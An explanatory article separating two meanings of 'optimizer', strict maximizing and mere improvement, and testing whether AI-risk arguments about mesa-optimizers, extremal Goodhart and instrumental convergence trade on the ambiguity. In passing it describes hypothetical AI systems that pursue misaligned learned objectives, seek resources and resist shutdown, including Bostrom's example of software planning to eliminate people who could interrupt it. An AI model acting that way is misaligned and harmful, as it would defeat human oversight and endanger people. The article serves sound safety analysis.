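# Optimizer as maximizer versus optimizer as any process that improves outcomes

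## Two meanings of "optimizer" and the arguments that rely on them

In computer science and in writing about the risks of AI, an optimizer is a system or process that selects among possibilities by some measure of how good they are. In the strict sense, it finds the best possibility available, while in the loose sense it is anything that makes outcomes better by the chosen measure, even if it stops well short of the best. Engineers can usually ignore the difference. It matters more in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, because some arguments there seem to show that AI systems will be optimizers in the loose sense, but their conclusions are about optimizers in the strict sense.

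Suppose a van driver has ten parcels to deliver, and the usual route is 75 km long. One program tries routes at random and returns the first one under 60 km, which is 58 km long. Another program finds the shortest possible route, which is 47 km long. The first program is an optimizer in the looser sense, because it shortened the trip by 17 km, but not in the stricter sense, because its route is 11 km longer than the shortest one.

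In real software, "optimizer" can refer to both behaviours. *PSY-TaLiRo* (2021) describes a toolbox for testing machines under software control. The toolbox looks for inputs that make a model of the machine break its requirements, and it gives each test a "robustness" value, which is negative when the machine fails. The search component is called the "optimizer". In one mode it stops at the first negative value, while in the other it keeps looking for lower values until its budget runs out.

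### Basic vocabulary

An *objective function* is a rule that gives each option or outcome a score. For the van, it could be negative route length, so that shorter routes score higher. The *option set* contains the options that a system can choose from or actually considers, here the 3,628,800 orders. An optimization problem in the textbook sense needs little more than these two. *Fundamentals of Optimization* (Rockafellar, 2007) defines it as maximizing or minimizing a function over a set, which often represents the choices open to someone. *Reasoning with Constraints*, a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that constraints only sort possible worlds into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas an optimization problem adds a preference among them and the goal is to find a best one.

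The *argmax* of an objective function $U$ over an option set $A$, written $\arg\max_{a \in A} U(a)$, is the option with the highest score, or the options if several tie. A *maximizer* is a system that chooses an argmax of its objective over its option set, as the second delivery program does. The first program is a *satisficer*, which accepts any option that scores at or above a set threshold. The *improvement sense* of "optimizer" covers both programs and any other process that raises a score above some baseline, whether or not it reaches the highest possible score.

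Often a system can't be sure what its choice will lead to. It can then rank options by *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

Suppose the motorway takes 50 minutes on nine days out of ten and 120 minutes on the tenth, while the back roads always take 60. If utility is minus the number of minutes, the motorway has an expected utility of −57 and the back roads −60, so a maximizer of expected utility takes the motorway. The options can also be *policies*, which are rules that assign an action to each situation. With a reliable radio, the policy "take the motorway unless the radio reports a jam" has an expected utility of −51, which is better than either fixed choice.

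A *proxy* is a measurable score that people use in place of the goal they care about. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples: schools measure test scores when they care about education, and people count steps when they care about health. Route length is also a proxy. The delivery firm presumably wants punctual parcels and no accidents, and the shortest route might pass a school when children are leaving.

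### Training algorithms

Machine learning mostly uses "optimizer" in the improvement sense. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function measures how badly the network does on its training data, and a training algorithm changes the parameters to bring the loss down. (Low is good here, so the target is a minimum. Putting a minus sign in front turns it into a maximum.) The basic algorithm, gradient descent, computes the slope of the loss at the current parameters and takes a small step downhill:

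$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after $t$ steps, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The rule uses only local information and never compares the current loss with the global minimum, the lowest loss that any setting of the parameters could give. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from a small batch of data at each step, and a popular variant called Adam also adapts the step size for each parameter. Programmers call all of these methods "optimizers".

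In at least one broad setting, these optimizers almost always miss the optimum. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2024) studies networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for the rest, on data that no setting of the parameters fits exactly. It proves that as the networks grow, the probability tends to one that even the best point of the training run has a loss strictly above the lowest possible value. The proof relies on neurons that happen to start out inactive on all the training data. The slope of the loss with respect to their parameters is zero, so training never changes them, although a network that used them could do better. Do and colleagues stress that training may still work very well. If it does, it must be because it reaches a loss close to the minimum.

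Gradient descent has better prospects when a network can fit its data exactly. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, nearly every point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. Gradient descent is still not guaranteed to reach one, because it may approach one of the rare exceptions.

Nobody expects a large language model to reach a global minimum. According to *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), after its main training run a model has reached neither a global minimum nor a strict local one, since further training still improves it. Practitioners tend to choose Adam or its relative AdamW because it works fast, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) observes, and seem to pay little attention to convergence guarantees.

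### Trained models

A training algorithm and the model it produces are different things, so whether one is an optimizer doesn't settle whether the other is. Gradient descent runs during training, and the trained model then turns inputs into outputs, such as a label for a photograph or a move in a game.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) built an influential framework on this difference. They call the training algorithm the *base optimizer*. A trained model that itself runs an optimization process is a *learned optimizer*, which they also call a *mesa-optimizer*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Their analogy is biological evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive success and produced humans, who make their own plans and sometimes choose not to have children. In the same way, a learned optimizer's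 objective might differ from the one its designers used in training.

Under their definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities, "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function", and explicitly represents that function. The elements need only score high, not highest, so both delivery programs would qualify. Their two examples set the same standard. Learning algorithms qualify because they "improve the parameters", and planning algorithms qualify because they pick plans that "do well".

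The definition is demanding in another respect, because it depends on what happens inside a system, not on how the system behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so, so the optimizer is the person who designed the cap. Hubinger defended this choice in an interview on the podcast AXRP, arguing that a model that searches and a model that relies on learned habits could behave identically throughout training and then behave differently in a new situation, so you can't distinguish them by their behaviour during training.

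The definition therefore only partly overlaps with the improvement sense. A machine that runs entirely on reflexes can reliably raise a score without doing any search. Hubinger and colleagues said that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition.

### Two arguments about extremes

*Extremal Goodhart* is a failure that arises because a proxy stops matching the goal at extreme proxy scores, outside the range where people saw them agree. It is named after Goodhart's law, economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) list it as one of four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built to measure, so that a relationship between measured wind and damage, learned in ordinary weather,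 fails in a storm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that typical outputs avoid the problem, but "optimizing too hard" leads out of the typical range.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to win at chess both do better if they have more computing power and nobody switches them off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates two claims in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of the thesis. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the further claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.

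### The possible equivocation

Arguments like these turn into predictions about AI only with a premise about what training produces. A simple way to join the pieces is this:

1. Training produces optimizers.
2. Optimizers push to extremes: they drive proxies to untested values, or gather resources and power well beyond what a modest task needs.
3. So training produces systems that push to extremes.

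The argument is valid only if "optimizer" means the same thing in both premises. The readily available evidence for premise 1 supports the improvement sense, since trained models do well on their objectives and some may search for high-scoring options. The readily available evidence for premise 2 concerns maximizers. If more resources always allow a slightly higher score, a system that always chooses the highest-scoring option will acquire them. But if premise 1 means that training produces systems that raise a score, and premise 2 means that systems that choose the highest-scoring option push to extremes, the conclusion does not follow.

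Hardly anyone states the argument this directly. The shift in meaning is more often spread over several pages. Soon after defining optimizers as systems that look for high scores, Hubinger and colleagues warn that unintended optimization could be dangerous if it leads a system to "take extremal actions" while "trying to maximize" its objective. The warning is conditional, so it isn't fallacious, but the definition doesn't establish that a system that looks for high scores is trying to maximize them. In a footnote, they acknowledge that they are assuming search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

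Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, comes closest to the full complaint, though she uses the term "goal-directedness". She accepts that commercial pressure and training may well favour goal-directed systems. But she argues that the kind of goal-directedness that implies a drive to control everything is utility maximization, which means always taking the action that a fixed utility function ranks highest given the system's beliefs. She calls machines that push towards a goal without maximizing "pseudo-agents". Her example is a house-tidying robot that consists of a huge number of rules like "if body is in hallway, move North". It would tidy the house but have no tendency to look for strange new ways of doing so.

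Grace also concedes that exact utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical system is a pseudo-agent somewhere on something like a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, and far along is a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the surrounding culture and building a mining empire. Humans fall well short of the far end, but they already seem to her close enough to maximizers "to be alarming". Her complaint is therefore not a quick refutation, because even if premise 2 were true only of perfect maximizers, which nobody could build, some imperfect ones look dangerous enough.

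Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the learned-optimization paper, points out a related shift in meaning in *Two senses of "optimizer"*. Skalse separates systems that solve a computational problem from systems that push their environment in some direction. His example of the shift is a passage where Bostrom imagines problem-solving software whose search for a solution turns up a plan to acquire more computers and get rid of people who might interrupt it. Skalse calls this an "unexplained jump". His distinction is independent of the one between maximizing and improving. A program that solves linear equations and inequalities for an exact optimum is a maximizer in the full sense, but it isn't aimed at changing anything outside the problem, because its options are only lists of numbers.

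### What would repair the argument

Someone could defend premise 1 in the strict sense by giving evidence that training produces maximizers. Without such evidence, there are two possible ways to repair the argument.

One repair is to show that the improvement sense is enough for premise 2. For extremal Goodhart, this means showing that a merely good proxy score can already lie outside the range where proxy and goal agree. For instrumental convergence, it means showing that a system with modest aims would still gain from extra resources or from avoiding shutdown, and that it would act on this. Showing that it would act is harder. Thorstad points out that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume agents that optimize their goals in something like the sense of expected-utility maximization, which is the assumption in dispute. The repair also has to be quantitative. As Grace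 says, nobody can tell whether the various pressures towards goal-directedness are strong enough to be dangerous without looking into both how strong they are and how much goal-directedness a disaster would take.

The other repair adds the premise that weak optimizers turn into strong ones. A commenter on *Two senses of “optimizer”* grants that a problem-solver won't usually rebuild itself into an agent that acts on the world, but points out that gradient descent can rebuild it from outside, so that the problem-solver appears early in training and the agent later. A system might also change itself. According to *coherence arguments*, an agent whose preferences are inconsistent loses out by its own standards, which gives it a reason to become more like a utility maximizer. Grace accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it reliably produces utility maximizers. She imagines an entity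 that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges and pears is unstable and decides to value the two equally. Its preferences still form a circle, from apples to bananas to pears and back to apples, so it is as incoherent as before.

The change could also come between generations of systems. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* accepts that pseudo-agents are possible but expects only the first general-purpose AIs that humans build to be pseudo-agents, not the superintelligent systems that come later. This gives up premise 1, read strictly, for the early systems, so the argument depends on what the later systems are like.

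## Choosing the best option: what maximizing requires

The premise that optimizers push to extremes is most plausible for maximizers, but even maximizers don't always do it. A maximizer takes the best option by some measure, and how extreme that option is depends on the measure and on what else was available. Written out in full, the argmax is a set:

$$\arg\max_{a \in A} U(a) = \{a \in A : U(a) \ge U(b) \text{ for every } b \in A\}$$

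When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximizes expected utility instead of $U$, so its choice also depends on its beliefs. A full description of a maximizer must therefore include its objective, its option set and, usually, the probabilities it assigns to outcomes.

### Objective, options and beliefs

A driver's choice between the motorway and the back roads depends on how likely she thinks a jam is. If she puts the chance at one in ten, as before, she takes the motorway. If she puts it at one in five, she expects the motorway to take 64 minutes and the back roads 60, so she takes the back roads. She is a maximizer in both cases, with the same objective and the same two options.

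Whether an agent maximizes also depends on which options are counted. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a decision theory textbook, describes someone who walks along the highway because it doesn't occur to them that they could take a nicer route through the park. They may well have chosen the best route they thought of, but a better one was open to them, and the textbook counts this as a mistake. Another example is an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone who can speak has the option of saying "181 and 457", which is the best option, but hardly anyone would choose it. An agent that always picked the best of everything it could physically do would need unlimited powers of calculation, so claims that a real system maximizes usually have to be about a much smaller set of options.

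Some option sets have no best member. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, borrows an example from John Pollock in which an immortal man owns a bottle of "EverBetter Wine". The wine improves so quickly that waiting another day is always better. The argmax over days is empty, and if the man waits as long as waiting is better, he never drinks the wine. Schmidtz suggests that the man could resolve to drink it by the end of the year, which makes New Year's Eve the best day, but only because of a limit he set himself.

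### The same rule over four options and over a million

Suppose a charity needs a subject line for an email to its donors. A program predicts what share of the donors would open the email with each candidate and picks the one with the highest prediction. The staff have written four: "What your gift paid for" (24%), "A letter from the clinic" (21%), "Thank you from all of us" (18%) and "Spring newsletter" (15%). The program picks the first, and the staff have no objection.

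Then the charity connects the program to a text generator that produces a million candidates. One of them is "We have charged your card £900", with a prediction of 71%, and the program picks it. The objective and the rule are the same, but the optimization strength has increased because the program now picks the best of a million candidates instead of the best of four.

Large sets matter here because rare things turn up in them. Say that one generated line in 10,000 is an alarming lie of this kind, and that every such lie scores above every honest line. If the generator had written only four candidates, the chance of a lie among them would have been about 0.04%. A million candidates will include about 100 lies, and the chance that they include none is less than one in $10^{43}$. (The same arithmetic applies to best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and a program keeps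 the one with the highest score.)

But a million rewordings of the staff's four lines would be about as harmless as the original four. The argmax rule goes wrong when the set includes options that score well for a reason the charity would reject. A bigger set is more likely to include such options, but it doesn't have to. So even in the strict sense of "optimizer", premise 2 needs a claim about which options the system can reach, in addition to the argmax rule.

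### Local and approximate maxima

A *global* maximum is the best option in the whole set. A *local* maximum only has to be at least as good as the options near it, where "near" depends on what counts as a small change. Suppose a delivery program starts with some order for the ten parcels and swaps two of them whenever that shortens the route. It stops at a 52 km route that no swap improves. There are 45 possible swaps, so this route is the best of 46, but the shortest route among all 3,628,800 orders is 47 km. You could call the program a failed maximizer over all the orders or a successful one over those 46.

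An *approximate* maximizer accepts any option whose score is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the highest:

$$U(a) \ge \max_{b \in A} U(b) - \varepsilon$$

This approximate standard differs from satisficing because it depends on the best available option, whereas a satisficer's threshold stays the same regardless of the options. A program can meet the standard without finding the best option. For example, if it has found a 47.5 km route and a proof that no route is shorter than 46.5 km, its route is at most 1 km longer than the shortest.

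A choice that falls slightly short of the maximum can still be extreme. About 100 of the charity's million lines are lies that outscore every honest one, so a program that picked at random from the top 50 would still send a lie. This supports Grace's worry that some imperfect maximizers are still dangerous. A local maximizer might do better. If it started from one of the staff's lines and changed one word at a time, it might never reach the lie, because the lines in between could score worse than its starting line.

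### Optimal and maximal options

In all these cases, any two options can be ranked because each is assigned a number. Preferences, however, may leave some pairs of options unranked. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other, and *maximal* if no other is better.

Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can prevent one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf thinks as hard as he can and still can't conclude that saving the city is at least as good as saving the people, or the reverse. If he also has a third option, preventing neither attack, which is worse than both, then saving the city and saving the people are each maximal, and nothing is optimal. Sen argues that Ashraf can sensibly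 choose either of the two, and that it isn't lazy or irrational to leave them unranked, since he reasoned carefully and couldn't rank them.

Unranked options are different from tied ones. If Ashraf thought the two rescues exactly equal, reducing the number of people endangered by the second attack from 1,000 to 999 ought to make him prefer rescuing the city. If he can't rank them, the change may not give him a preference. A single utility function can't represent unranked options, because it has to give one rescue a number higher than, lower than or equal to the other's. Sen also separates unranked options from options that people can't measure in the same units. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can easily choose between them even without a common unit.

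A gap in the ranking can also be temporary. In the old story, Buridan's ass starves between two haystacks because it can't work out which is better. Sen says one stack probably was better, but the ass should have gone to either one instead of starving. Much earlier, in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) had given two reasons to pay attention to the act of choosing. People, like the ass, may have to choose before they have finished judging, and they may care about the process, including who does the choosing. A guest might like the last slice of cake if someone hands it to her, but not if she has to take it.

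A maximizer of one objective function always chooses an optimal option, which is more than Sen's weaker standard requires. That standard only rules out options that are worse than some alternative, so an agent with incomplete preferences can meet it without having a single score to maximize.

### Capping the score

An agent is still a maximizer if its score is capped to keep it from rising without limit. Suppose a customer orders 100 paperclips, and the utility of $n$ paperclips is $\min(n, 100)/100$, so the full order scores 1 and further clips add nothing. If a machine is certain to fill the order, making exactly 100 clips ties with making a million, and the argmax rule allows either.

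When outcomes are uncertain, there is always some expected utility left to gain, even if utility can never exceed 1. Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of failing and delivering nothing. Using one machine has an expected utility of 0.99. Adding an independent backup raises it to 0.9999, and a second raises it to 0.999999. A maximizer prefers two backups to one. If it can always add another machine without lowering its score, there is no best plan, just as there was no best day for the wine. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 could accept the single machine. A bounded goal therefore doesn't by itself settle arguments about resource use, because the bound doesn't limit how much effort a maximizer puts into the last fraction of utility.

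Schmidtz draws the corresponding distinction for people between moderation, which concerns how much you want, and satisficing, which concerns how you go about getting it. Someone with modest wants may insist on meeting them in the best possible way, while someone whose idea of "satisfactory" is being a millionaire by thirty can be a satisficer.

### When searching has a cost

Stopping early looks like a sure sign of satisficing. It isn't, because a maximizer that counts the cost of looking will stop early too. Schmidtz describes people walking down a cafeteria line. A satisficer takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough. A simple optimizer looks at everything, or at as much as time allows, and then takes the best. But there is also a more "subtle" optimizer, who stops once further search isn't worth its expected cost. If $p$ is the chance of finding something better, $g$ the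 gain over the best option so far and $c$ the cost of searching on, she stops when

$$p\,g - c < 0$$

This can produce exactly the behaviour of a satisficer. Suppose a tenant is viewing flats that are worth anything from 0 to 100 points to her, all values being equally likely. Each viewing costs 2 points, and she can go back to a flat she saw earlier. If the best so far is worth $z$, the next one beats it with probability $(100-z)/100$, and the average gain when it does is $(100-z)/2$. So the expected gain from one more viewing is

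$$\frac{100-z}{100} \cdot \frac{100-z}{2} = \frac{(100-z)^2}{200}$$

which equals the cost of 2 when $z = 80$. She should take the first flat worth 80 or more, and so would a satisficer with a threshold of 80. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a much more general problem, in which each source of options has its own search cost and its own distribution of rewards. The best strategy is again to use thresholds. The searcher works out a "reservation price" for each source, tries the sources with the highest prices first, and stops when the best find so far is at least as good as every remaining price.

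If each viewing subtracts only half a point, the subtle optimizer's threshold rises to 90, while the satisficer still stops at 80 unless he has a reason to revise his standard. Only the subtle optimizer has to estimate $p$ and $g$. Schmidtz mentions Jay Rosenberg, who resolved to buy the first house that had at least 85% of the features on his list. The first house he saw scored 85%, so he bought it and stayed.

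In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin found experimentally that most subjects looked at options one after another and stopped when they reached a certain level of utility. They interpret this as satisficing, as in the economist Herbert Simon's model. But the level shifted systematically with the decision environment, as you would also expect if subjects were weighing the effort of searching further, though this doesn't show that they were calculating anything.

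Even subtle optimizing can take more effort than it is worth. To find the best moment to stop comparing toothpastes, you would need to know how likely you are to find a better one, and Schmidtz notes that this information may not be worth gathering. At some point people have to settle for a rough answer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* partly answers this problem by noting that the principle of maximizing expected utility specifies which acts an agent should choose but leaves open how the agent arrives at them. Someone who brushes their teeth every morning out of habit may reliably be doing the best thing with almost no thought, and a musician who stopped to compute the expected utility of the next note would play worse. So a maximizer needn't be an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires an internal search.

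### Does every agent maximize something?

If habits and early stopping can both be maximizing, it is tempting to say that every agent maximizes something. In one sense this is true. Let $\pi(h)$ be the action that an agent takes after history $h$, where the history is everything that has happened to it so far, and define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

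Whatever an agent does, its actions maximize some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with an example from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, a creature that just twitches. Some utility function ranks that exact sequence of twitches above everything else the creature could have done.

Imagine a machine that makes one paperclip a second but pauses for one second in every hundred. If the objective is the number of clips, and the machine could run without pausing, it isn't a maximizer, because it makes 99 clips where it could have made 100. But if it would overheat without the pauses and break down within a week, pausing may well maximize the number of clips over a year. If the controller has no way to skip the pause, running continuously isn't one of its options. Someone could also say that the machine maximizes a function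 that gives a point for making a clip in each of the first 99 seconds and a point for pausing in the hundredth.

The overheating explanation can be tested, because a machine that pauses only to protect its output should stop pausing once it has a good enough fan. The function built to fit the behaviour can't be tested this way, because its defender can write a new function if the machine stops pausing and keep the old one if it doesn't. Using the old function to predict that the pauses will continue requires assuming that the machine will follow its old pattern, and the function adds nothing to that assumption. Many other functions fit everything the machine has done up to noon today, and some of them give the highest score to running non-stop from then on.

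Premise 1 can't be rescued by the fact that everything maximizes something, because the twitching creature is also a maximizer in that sense and it isn't pushing anything to an extreme. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that any history of behaviour is compatible with being coherent, so coherence doesn't logically require an agent to be goal-directed. The machine's pauses aren't reassuring either. They leave it 1% short of maximizing clips, but if its behaviour during the other 99 seconds was dangerous before, it still is.

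The claim that a system maximizes something is informative when someone names the objective before looking at the behaviour, or finds it represented inside the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) takes the first approach and doesn't require the system to maximize perfectly. For a stated utility function, it models agents at every level of competence, each acting as randomly as its level allows. It then measures how much better the best of these models predicts the real behaviour than a guess that all actions are equally likely. If the paperclip machine can either run or pause in each second, it scores about 0.92 bits per second out of a possible 1 with clips as the objective, and a machine that runs or pauses at random scores 0. A machine that avoided making clips whenever it could would score 1, because its behaviour isn't random either, though the paper suggests marking such cases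 with a minus sign.

The pausing machine would still get a perfect score on the function built to fit it, so the choice of function needs to be constrained. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses a definition by Vanessa Kosoy that relies on simplicity priors, which give complicated candidates less weight than simple ones. A function that lists the creature's every twitch is about as long as the list, so it gets very little weight. The penalty has less effect on the pausing machine's function, because "make clips, but pause every hundredth second" is barely longer than "make clips".

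## Improving outcomes without choosing the best

In the improvement sense, whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on which baseline its score has to beat. The baseline for the delivery programs was the usual 75 km route, but a process that beats one baseline may not beat another.

### Better than what?

One option is to compare the result with an earlier state. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft introduction to optimization*, says that optimization occurs when a system's state improves over time by some criterion. Another option is to compare it with a random draw from everything that could have happened. You can also compare it with what would have happened if the system hadn't been there. These comparisons often agree, but not always:

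| Process | Better than the earlier state? | Better than a random draw? | Better than the world without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C through a freezing night | No | Yes | Yes |
| A program edits the answers to a four-option quiz and raises the score from 5% to 10% | Yes | No | Yes |
| A program turns a 47 km route into a 52 km one | No | Yes | No |
| A good Go player wins while a champion waits to take over | Yes | Yes | No |

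The room was already at 20 °C at dusk, so the thermostat hasn't improved anything since then, but without it the room would have been very cold by morning. The quiz program did improve the answers, although guessing would have averaged 25%. The third program made the route worse, yet 52 km is still much shorter than most of the possible orders. (The Go player comes up again below.)

The right baseline depends on why you are asking. The delivery firm cares whether a program's route is better than the one the firm already has, while someone considering switching a system off needs to know what would happen without it.

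Some baselines are also easier to define than others. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski distinguishes processes that try many options and output one from processes that get a single attempt, such as a heat-seeking missile. The route program's options are all in the computer, so anyone can compare its choice with one drawn at random. The missile flies only one path, so judging that path means imagining others and deciding how likely each would have been, which Demski considers very subjective.

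### Optimization strength in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a measure of optimization strength in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank the possible outcomes by preference, find the share that are at least as good as the one the system reached, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

$$\text{bits}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{y \in X : y \succeq x\}|}{|X|}$$

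Here $X$ is the set of possible outcomes, and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ is at least as good as $x$. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as $x$. If some outcomes are likelier than others, you can replace this share with the probability of doing at least as well as $x$ without optimization.

Suppose there are 1,024 possible routes, all of different lengths, and the shortest is 47 km. One program measures every route and returns the shortest. Another draws routes at random until it finds one under 48 km, and only the 47 km route qualifies. A third has the 47 km route stored in memory and returns it without comparing it to anything. All three results are in the top 1 of 1,024, so they all count as 10 bits:

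$$-\log_2 \frac{1}{1024} = 10$$

The program that measures every route is a maximizer and the one with the threshold is a satisficer, but you can't tell which is which from their scores in bits. A satisficer can even score higher than a maximizer. If 16 of the routes are under 50 km and the satisficer accepts any of them, its result averages about 7.2 bits. A maximizer that compares only 16 randomly chosen routes and returns the shortest averages a little under 5 bits.

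The zero point of the scale is slightly odd. The worst outcome scores 0 bits, the median scores 1, and a random draw from the 1,024 routes averages about 1.4. Altair gets around this by measuring the difference between two states. If $p_x$ is the probability of a state at least as good as $x$, then going from $x$ to $y$ counts as

$$\log_2 \frac{p_x}{p_y}$$

bits. Say you toss three fair coins and want heads. Half of the eight possible results have at least two heads, so two heads score 1 bit, while three heads score 3 bits. Turning over the last tail adds 2 bits, and turning it back takes them away. This measures improvement on an earlier state, but on a scale that random draws define.

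The scale depends on what you assume beforehand. Altair imagines a rocket that brings samples back to Earth from another planet. If the samples could equally well have ended up anywhere in the space between the two planets, their arrival counts for a huge number of bits. It counts for fewer if you already know where the rocket took off and how much energy its fuel releases. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the assumption explicit as a "default distribution" over what would happen if the agent did nothing. A commenter on that post objects that finding the default distribution is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but the formula reflects that difference only if you have already included it in the distribution.

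The measure also uses only the ranking of outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to include utilities, but the resulting measure depends on how bad the worst conceivable outcome is. The number of attempts doesn't affect the original score either. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought a program that finds the highest of many peaks seems more powerful than one that climbs a single hill, even if a random draw would be equally unlikely to match either result. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, which the measure isn't meant to capture.

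### Bottle caps and livers

A measurement in bits describes a result but doesn't identify which system caused it. An obvious test is to imagine removing a system, or making it act randomly, and check whether the score would drop. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI researcher Daniel Filan argues that this test gives the wrong answers. A bottle cap is only a rigid object, but it passes the test because water is much more likely to escape from an open bottle.

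Yudkowsky's answer to this case is that it only makes sense to call something an optimizer if doing so shortens the description of what happens, and if there is no better description that leaves optimization out. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is enough, and you needn't add that it wants to. Similarly, "a rigid object of this shape" covers everything the cap does. The same requirement guards against objectives that merely list whatever a system did.

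Filan then gives the example of his own liver, which is much harder to describe. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, so his liver makes his bank balance far higher. But it seems wrong to him to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

The test can also miss real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines himself playing Go well, thinking through the moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but nobody would conclude that he is trying to lose. His goal may be to win by himself, in which case removing him does lower the score, but then you have to know the goal before you can run the test.

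Filan thinks a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system, as Hubinger and colleagues' search definition later did. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he still knew of no definition that would let people tell from a system's workings whether it was an optimizer.

### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) looks at the whole system, including whatever is being changed, instead of trying to identify the part responsible for the improvement. He defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any state in a broad *basin of attraction* towards a much smaller set of *target* states, and keeps doing so if something disturbs it along the way.

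His main example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by gradient descent on $(x^2 - 2)^2$. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it. If you overwrite the guess with 3 while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414. In other programs, overwriting a variable in the middle of a calculation usually ruins the result.

Flint is not quite right that the first guess can be any number. If you overwrite the guess with −3, the program goes to −1.414, and at exactly 0 it stops because the slope there is zero. With his step size, very large guesses make it overshoot further each time. The program is still an optimizing system, but its basin is smaller than he says.

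The delivery program that swaps parcels is another optimizing system. It can start from any order, and if you shuffle the parcels halfway through, it continues from the new order. Its target set contains every order where it could get stuck, including the 52 km route, and Flint's definition doesn't require the targets to be the best states, or even good ones.

Natural selection fits if you describe the case narrowly. When a few bacteria in a dish are resistant to an antibiotic, adding the antibiotic tends to make the population mostly resistant. Adding some vulnerable bacteria only delays this. The basin doesn't include every population, since one with no resistant members may die out. A target for evolution in general is harder to name, because what survives in one environment may do badly in another.

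A thermostat, its heater and the room together form an optimizing system. The room reaches about 20 °C from any temperature the heater can cope with, and it recovers if someone opens a window for a few minutes. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter test for agents: a system must be one that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had rewired the heater to cool. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because they would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. The paper also points out that Flint's definition doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is the environment.

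The bottle cap fails Flint's test because the system reaches the target states, those with the water inside the bottle, only if it starts in one of them. A drop of water placed outside doesn't go back in. Flint thinks the question of whether the liver is "the optimizer" has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

The definition has awkward consequences of its own. An animal trapped somewhere without food will starve wherever it starts, even if it is moved around or given one meal. So the animal and its surroundings count as an optimizing system with starvation as the target, even though the animal spends all its time looking for food. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, accepts that any system that settles into a small set of states is an optimizer, and reserves the word "agent" for the more interesting ones.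 It also says that no formal definition of an optimizing system is currently accepted.

### Solvers that never improve

Another objection is that some optimizers don't improve anything over time. To minimize $(x - 3)^2 + 5$, a program can work out the slope, $2(x - 3)$, set it to zero and solve for $x = 3$. It doesn't start with a guess and improve it. Programs like this also don't necessarily recover from disturbances. If you change a number halfway through the standard step-by-step method for solving linear equations, the error usually carries through to the answer.

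Flint's concept doesn't seem to cover every algorithm that people call an optimizer. We could include the others by saying that the computer's memory starts with arbitrary contents and ends up containing the right answer, but then a program that always prints "7" would also be an optimizing system, with "7" as its target.

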